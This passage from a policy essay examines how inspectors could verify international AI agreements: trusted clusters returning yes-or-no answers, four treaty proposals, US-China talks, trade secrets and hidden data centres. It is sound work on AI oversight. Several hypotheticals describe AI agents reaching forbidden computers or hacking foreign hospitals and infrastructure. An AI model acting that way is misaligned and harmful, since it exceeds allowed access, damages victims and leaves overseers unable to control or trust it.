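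Hiring inspectors would also be difficult. The IAEA pays its inspectors on the UN salary scale, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. An inspectorate could borrow staff from companies or governments, but those staff might favour their old employers or hope to return to them. Long cooling-off periods would reduce these conflicts of interest but put off many of the best candidates. AI systems could do some of the reading, but inspectors would need a reason to trust those systems, which a company under inspection might have built.

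### A yes-or-no answer without the files

At a chemical plant, managed access can mean covering a machine so that inspectors cannot see it. An AI company needs a way to let inspectors learn specific facts from its files without reading them. For example, inspectors might want to know whether any of the company's AI agents contacted a computer outside an approved list in June. They could check this in the company's logs, but the logs also contain customers' data and the company's code.

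Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they know nobody has rigged them. The company guards the room and controls everything that leaves it, including people, drives and radio signals. Both sides read the checking program in advance. The company then loads its June logs, the program compares every address with the approved list, and only a "yes" or "no" leaves the cluster.

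Inspectors could use the same arrangement to check a model. The company would load the weights, and the program would confirm that their fingerprint matched that of the model on sale, run an agreed safety test and report whether the model passed. The inspectors would never see the weights, and the company would not need to see the test questions, which it might otherwise train the model to answer.

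A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, and the trillion-weight model contains 16 trillion bits, so inspectors could not steal it by asking such questions. But they could still learn something valuable from a single answer, such as whether the company uses a certain training method. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the program.

Some recent chips can do a similar job without a special room. Their "confidential computing" feature runs an agreed program on private data from both sides and shows each side only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the feature can already support some kinds of verification but is probably not secure against every state.

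None of this proves that the company loaded the right files. If it had removed the one day of June logs that showed a violation, the program would correctly report that it found none in the remaining logs. An independent recorder on the company's network connection would make such an omission easier to catch, but only if somebody had installed it before June. The program could also miss an agent that reached a forbidden computer through an approved one. A "no" therefore means that the agreed program found no violation in the data the company supplied, and how reassuring that is depends on the cameras, meters and interviews that support the data.

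If the answer were "yes", the inspectors would know that an agent had contacted a forbidden computer, but not which agent, what it took or whether anyone noticed. To find out, they would have to ask more questions or read part of the log. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the inspectors a fixed amount of extra information, or having human auditors volunteer to work in isolation while they examine the files. The company would have to agree to these steps in advance, because it would have a strong incentive to dispute them after a "yes".

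## Proposed inspection agreements for AI and the objections to them

Several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would settle in advance when inspectors may visit an AI developer and what they may see. Some agreements would let frontier AI development continue under supervision, while others would halt it, perhaps for decades. Most omit at least one clause that would matter if a state refused an inspection.

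### Four proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would promote AI as well as monitor it, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. It would begin with national AI safety institutes testing models and sharing results. Governments would then agree common standards, and the agency would check whether companies kept to them. It would try out inspections of data centres only in the fifth and last phase. Inspectors might open randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

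A second treaty would provide the penalty by barring its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield argues that this would hurt states denied the chips because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, and because the firms that make them and the specialised equipment used to produce them are all in the United States and allied countries. A government could make the same threat at home by stopping any company that refused oversight from building up a large stock of chips.

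The threat would be weakest against the two countries that matter most. The United States designs many of the chips, and Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency, partly because of mutual suspicion and fears of espionage. China is also trying to replace American chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, though he thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The threat would work better on importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

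The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until it can be done safely. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-class chips together outside a monitored facility.

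At 4×10¹⁴ operations per second each, 16 chips would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. A site with 100,000 chips would take about seven hours, which is too little time for anyone to request an inspection. The draft therefore gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips in monitored facilities, and challenge inspections would mainly help find hidden ones.

*Article X*, from a version of the treaty published with MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes these challenge inspections. A state can request one, or the agency's analysts can prompt one with information from sources such as whistleblowers. If a majority of the Executive Council approves, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections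 a year, unless the council changes the limit.

This is much faster than the chemical weapons procedure, which can keep inspectors outside an undeclared site for five days. But a company can move a model over a network instead of by vehicle. A two-terabyte set of weights could leave over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour, and the article has no rule for freezing a site's network connections or preserving its logs.

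In MIRI's paper, the council starts with only two members, the United States and China, so a majority requires both. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites until the council grew. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, although the agency would keep lists of people the parties had already accepted.

A state that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other members could eventually "disrupt" its AI development by whatever means they had. Iran's response to being bombed suggests that force might end inspections without stopping the work. The draft applies to companies through national law. One clause would void contract terms that stop staff from reporting violations, and member states would have to offer whistleblowers asylum. China seems very unlikely to sign a treaty that obliges the United States to take in Chinese engineers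 who inform on their employers, but without some protection very few of those engineers would talk.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found in their treaty data that states rarely accuse a great power's ally. They propose an organisation designed to carry out inspections without one state having to accuse another. It would continuously collect figures on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

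With an automatic trigger, a government wouldn't have to reveal its intelligence or quarrel with a powerful state, but there would be false alarms. If, for illustration, the organisation checked 500 data centres once a week and 1 percent of the checks produced a false alarm, it would order about 260 needless visits a year. That is slightly more than the OPCW's annual total of industry inspections before the pandemic. This might be tolerable, and frequent visits would make each one less insulting. The proposal doesn't specify who could block a visit or what happens if a state ignores the trigger, and it relies partly on data that companies volunteer.

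*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on national institutes. These institutes or other public bodies would evaluate models above a certain amount of training computation during development, with access to at least some of the models' internals. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure the developer paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. The treaty would need both the United States and China, and would ideally cover military models too.

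Scholefield and colleagues say much less about inspection. They list routine and challenge inspections among the ways to verify the treaty, and suggest that an international body might arouse less suspicion than one state's officials. They do not specify what would trigger a visit, who could veto it or what the consequences of a refusal would be. The duty to pause a model also depends on the institute's willingness to say no to its own government and its country's most valuable companies.

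| Proposal | Who consents | What triggers a visit | Who can block it | What refusal costs | How it binds companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's International AI Agency | States that join | Routine audits, probably with random selection | Not specified | Access to advanced chips | National rules, backed by limits on buying chips |
| MIRI's draft | States that join | Credible information and a council majority | The United States or China, while they are the only council members | Sanctions, then possible disruption of AI projects | National bans on large unmonitored groups of chips and on some research |
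| Andersson Sundén and colleagues' hybrid | States that join | A routine schedule, a state's request or an automatic alarm | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified in detail; some data is voluntary |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States, including the United States and China | Not specified for inspections; audits take place during development | Not specified | Not specified | National rules on audits, pauses and cloud reporting |

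### What governments have said

About 20 states signed a statement at the UN on 22 September 2026 that called on members to explore an institution that could "enable verification". Exploring an institution doesn't commit a signatory to admit inspectors, but the statement shows that the idea has supporters in government.

President Trump rejected global control of AI at the same assembly. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which his administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. He has been more willing to deal with China directly.

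In September, the United States and China discussed AI for the first time within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due in November. Bessent said beforehand the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

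Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA reports that no written statement included this. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the entire November exchange.

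Neither result gives anyone a right to inspect. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance with the military agreement. Checking compliance would mean reading the records of military command systems, which each country would be very reluctant to show the other.

The incident channel is more promising, but its details are missing. On 17 November, the day before the summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. In the same article, Kyle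 Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips on 16 November, including access through rented data centres abroad. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he carries this out, more of the world's AI computing will be in the United States, where inspectors need American consent to enter.

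The EU depends less on these talks because the AI Act gives it powers of its own, but those powers do not cover most of what a treaty inspectorate would look for, such as a military laboratory or an undeclared data centre.

### Secrets, and what better monitoring reveals

Fear of losing trade secrets has damaged a verification system before. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason. The convention still has no standing inspectorate. The lobbying contributed to this, but War on the Rocks notes that disputes over biodefence and export controls did too.

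Belfield's answer is to inspect only the largest data centres and to look at very little inside them. An inspector who checks a few racks for tampering doesn't need to read the company's code. MIRI's draft would require inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the treaty, but MIRI accepts that verification may leak sensitive information and considers this justified to avoid extinction. A company or government that thinks extinction is much less likely will not find that convincing.

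The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks makes the objection harder to answer. It argues that better technology, which people often hope will let inspectors learn more while intruding less, also helps the inspecting state work out things it was never meant to know. Even totals of chip use, collected over time, could show how often a laboratory runs big experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is in a crisis. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might extract from the data it hands over today.

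Frequent checks reveal more about a developer's business, but infrequent ones can detect a violation too late. Suppose that inspectors may ask a developer every day whether any training run is above the agreed limit, and get only a yes or a no. After a year, the answers would show when the developer worked on its largest projects. Inspectors would learn far less by asking once a quarter. But a site with 100,000 chips can finish a 10²⁶ run in 29 days, so the answer could come two months after an illegal run had ended.

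The article proposes a design rule called "filterability", under which the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The trusted computers that both sides secure together would be one way to attempt this. According to War on the Rocks, it is conjecture whether such a system would withstand a state adversary.

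The rule also works better for some inspections than for others. To find out whether a company's chips exceeded a limit, engineers can at least try to isolate the answer. If an AI agent has hacked a foreign hospital, investigators need to know what it was told to do, what it took and who noticed, and much of that is in the files the company most wants to keep private. In that case, the practical way to protect those files is to restrict the investigation to one agent and a few days, and to let investigators read the records without copying them.

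### Why the leader would agree

Advance warning of a rival's training run is most useful to the country that is behind. According to War on the Rocks, if the leading country believes its lead could become permanent, giving warning only helps others respond in time. The US government appears to share this view. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

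MIRI replies that the American lead over China is short. It estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It also argues that a superintelligence nobody could control would threaten every country, including the one that built it. MIRI concedes that its proposed agreement would give up the American lead, and that neither government was worried enough to sign it.

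The leader also has a more modest reason to accept some inspection. The country with the most agents, and the most capable ones, is likely to have the most accidents abroad. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in November that if an AI agent got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. The United States could say through the new channel that it was an accident, but China could not check. An inspector who had read the agent's instructions could help show that the United States had not ordered an attack.

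This gives the leader a motive for inspections after an incident, but not for limits on its training. It has that motive only if it expects to be innocent. A government that had used agents for espionage would worry that inspectors might confirm the accusation, and both countries have large intelligence services.

### Hidden sites and a slow inspectorate

Inspectors cannot visit a data centre they don't know about, and how serious this is depends on what the agreement forbids. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would take about a month to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, but nearly eight years for one of 10²⁶. Some hidden sites of that size could therefore be tolerable under an agreement about the largest training runs, but not under a ban at MIRI's level.

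MIRI's proposal therefore requires finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. New chips will soon outnumber the old, but the paper argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The search would use satellites, customs records, police work and informants, and the paper notes that each country would assume the other was hiding some chips.

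Progress in research makes the search harder. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, the hidden site could do in about a day what now takes it a month. The paper therefore proposes restricting the research itself and monitoring the people who can do it, probably thousands or tens of thousands. This may be necessary for the ban it advocates, but it would be far more intrusive than inspecting data centres. Concealment is less of an obstacle after a break-in, because the victim can often tell investigators which company's agent to ask about.

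The inspectorate might also be too slow. The IAEA dates from 1957 but did not have its standard safeguards agreement until the early 1970s. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Even researchers who favour a limit on computation disagree about where to put it. The limits in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

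MIRI proposes a very small council that can change the rules quickly. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set and revise the threshold. Both arrangements would be faster than a conference of a hundred governments, but they would make it easier for a few powerful states to control the system. A treaty could let technical staff update tests and measuring methods but require the members' agreement for any new right to enter buildings or read files. States might accept this because inspectors' access, the part they fear most, would not change without them.

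Companies could also capture an inspectorate by hiring its staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, and already loses expertise as a result. If an AI inspectorate had the same rule, people who knew its methods would regularly have to look for new work, and many of the best offers would come from the companies they had inspected. Higher pay and longer contracts would help, but governments would have to fund both.

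### A staged arrangement

Belfield and MIRI both expect an agreement to grow in stages. Governments could build the first agreements from existing parts, starting with those that need the fewest permissions.

**Mutual recognition of auditors.** Illinois law will require large developers to have yearly audits from 2028, and the European Commission can already appoint experts to evaluate models. A developer could hire an auditor that several authorities trust, and those authorities could agree to accept the same report. This needs the consent of the developer and each authority, but no treaty. One practical reason for recognition, according to Scholefield and colleagues, is that safety institutes may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so other governments will have to rely on their results. Recognition would probably end if a foreign regulator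 asked for the evidence behind a report and the developer withheld it on grounds of US national security.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. Extending joint testing to more countries would require the developer's agreement and the host government's permission. The British institute failed to get access to Mythos 5.1, which shows that joint testing can stop at this stage even between close allies.

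The United States and China could begin by each running the same tests on a model that anyone can download and comparing the results, so neither would have to open a company's systems. Britain and the United States planned a similar exercise on a publicly accessible model when their institutes agreed to cooperate. A US-China exercise would fit Bessent's offer to compare testing practices and would show whether the two countries measure the same dangers in the same way. Cooperation would probably not extend to unreleased models, which are the ones other governments most want information about.

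Under a proposal for access after an incident, a developer whose agent broke into a foreign system would preserve the logs at once, and a small team from both countries would read the relevant part on the company's premises. Australia could have used such an arrangement after the Medicare breach. A company could agree to this for a single case, but dependable access would require the host state to promise it and to pass a law requiring companies to keep logs and admit the team. In the United States, Congress would have to pass that law, which would need to allow for warrants and export controls.

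Allies could try such inspections first. The United States might accept an Australian team under American escort, particularly if Australia treated American investigators the same way. They would probably disagree most about who selects the records, because a company would much rather hand over a file it had prepared than let foreigners search for what it had left out. The United States and China might not agree to share even prepared files, in which case each government would receive only the other's assurances.

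Two states could agree to reciprocal visits, with each opening a few declared data centres a year to the other's inspectors. The inspectors would count the chips and compare them with the register. The United States and Russia ran a similar system for missiles under New START. A system for AI would require a formal agreement between the two governments and a law in the United States, and China would have to decide in advance which information was secret. The companies that owned the sites would also have to cooperate.

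The United States and China would probably struggle to agree on which sites to inspect. The same chips can serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so each government would have a reason to exclude its most important data centres. They might still agree to inspections of one or two purely commercial sites. Inspectors would learn little about the rest of each country's computing, but both governments would find out whether the procedure worked before anyone needed it in a crisis.
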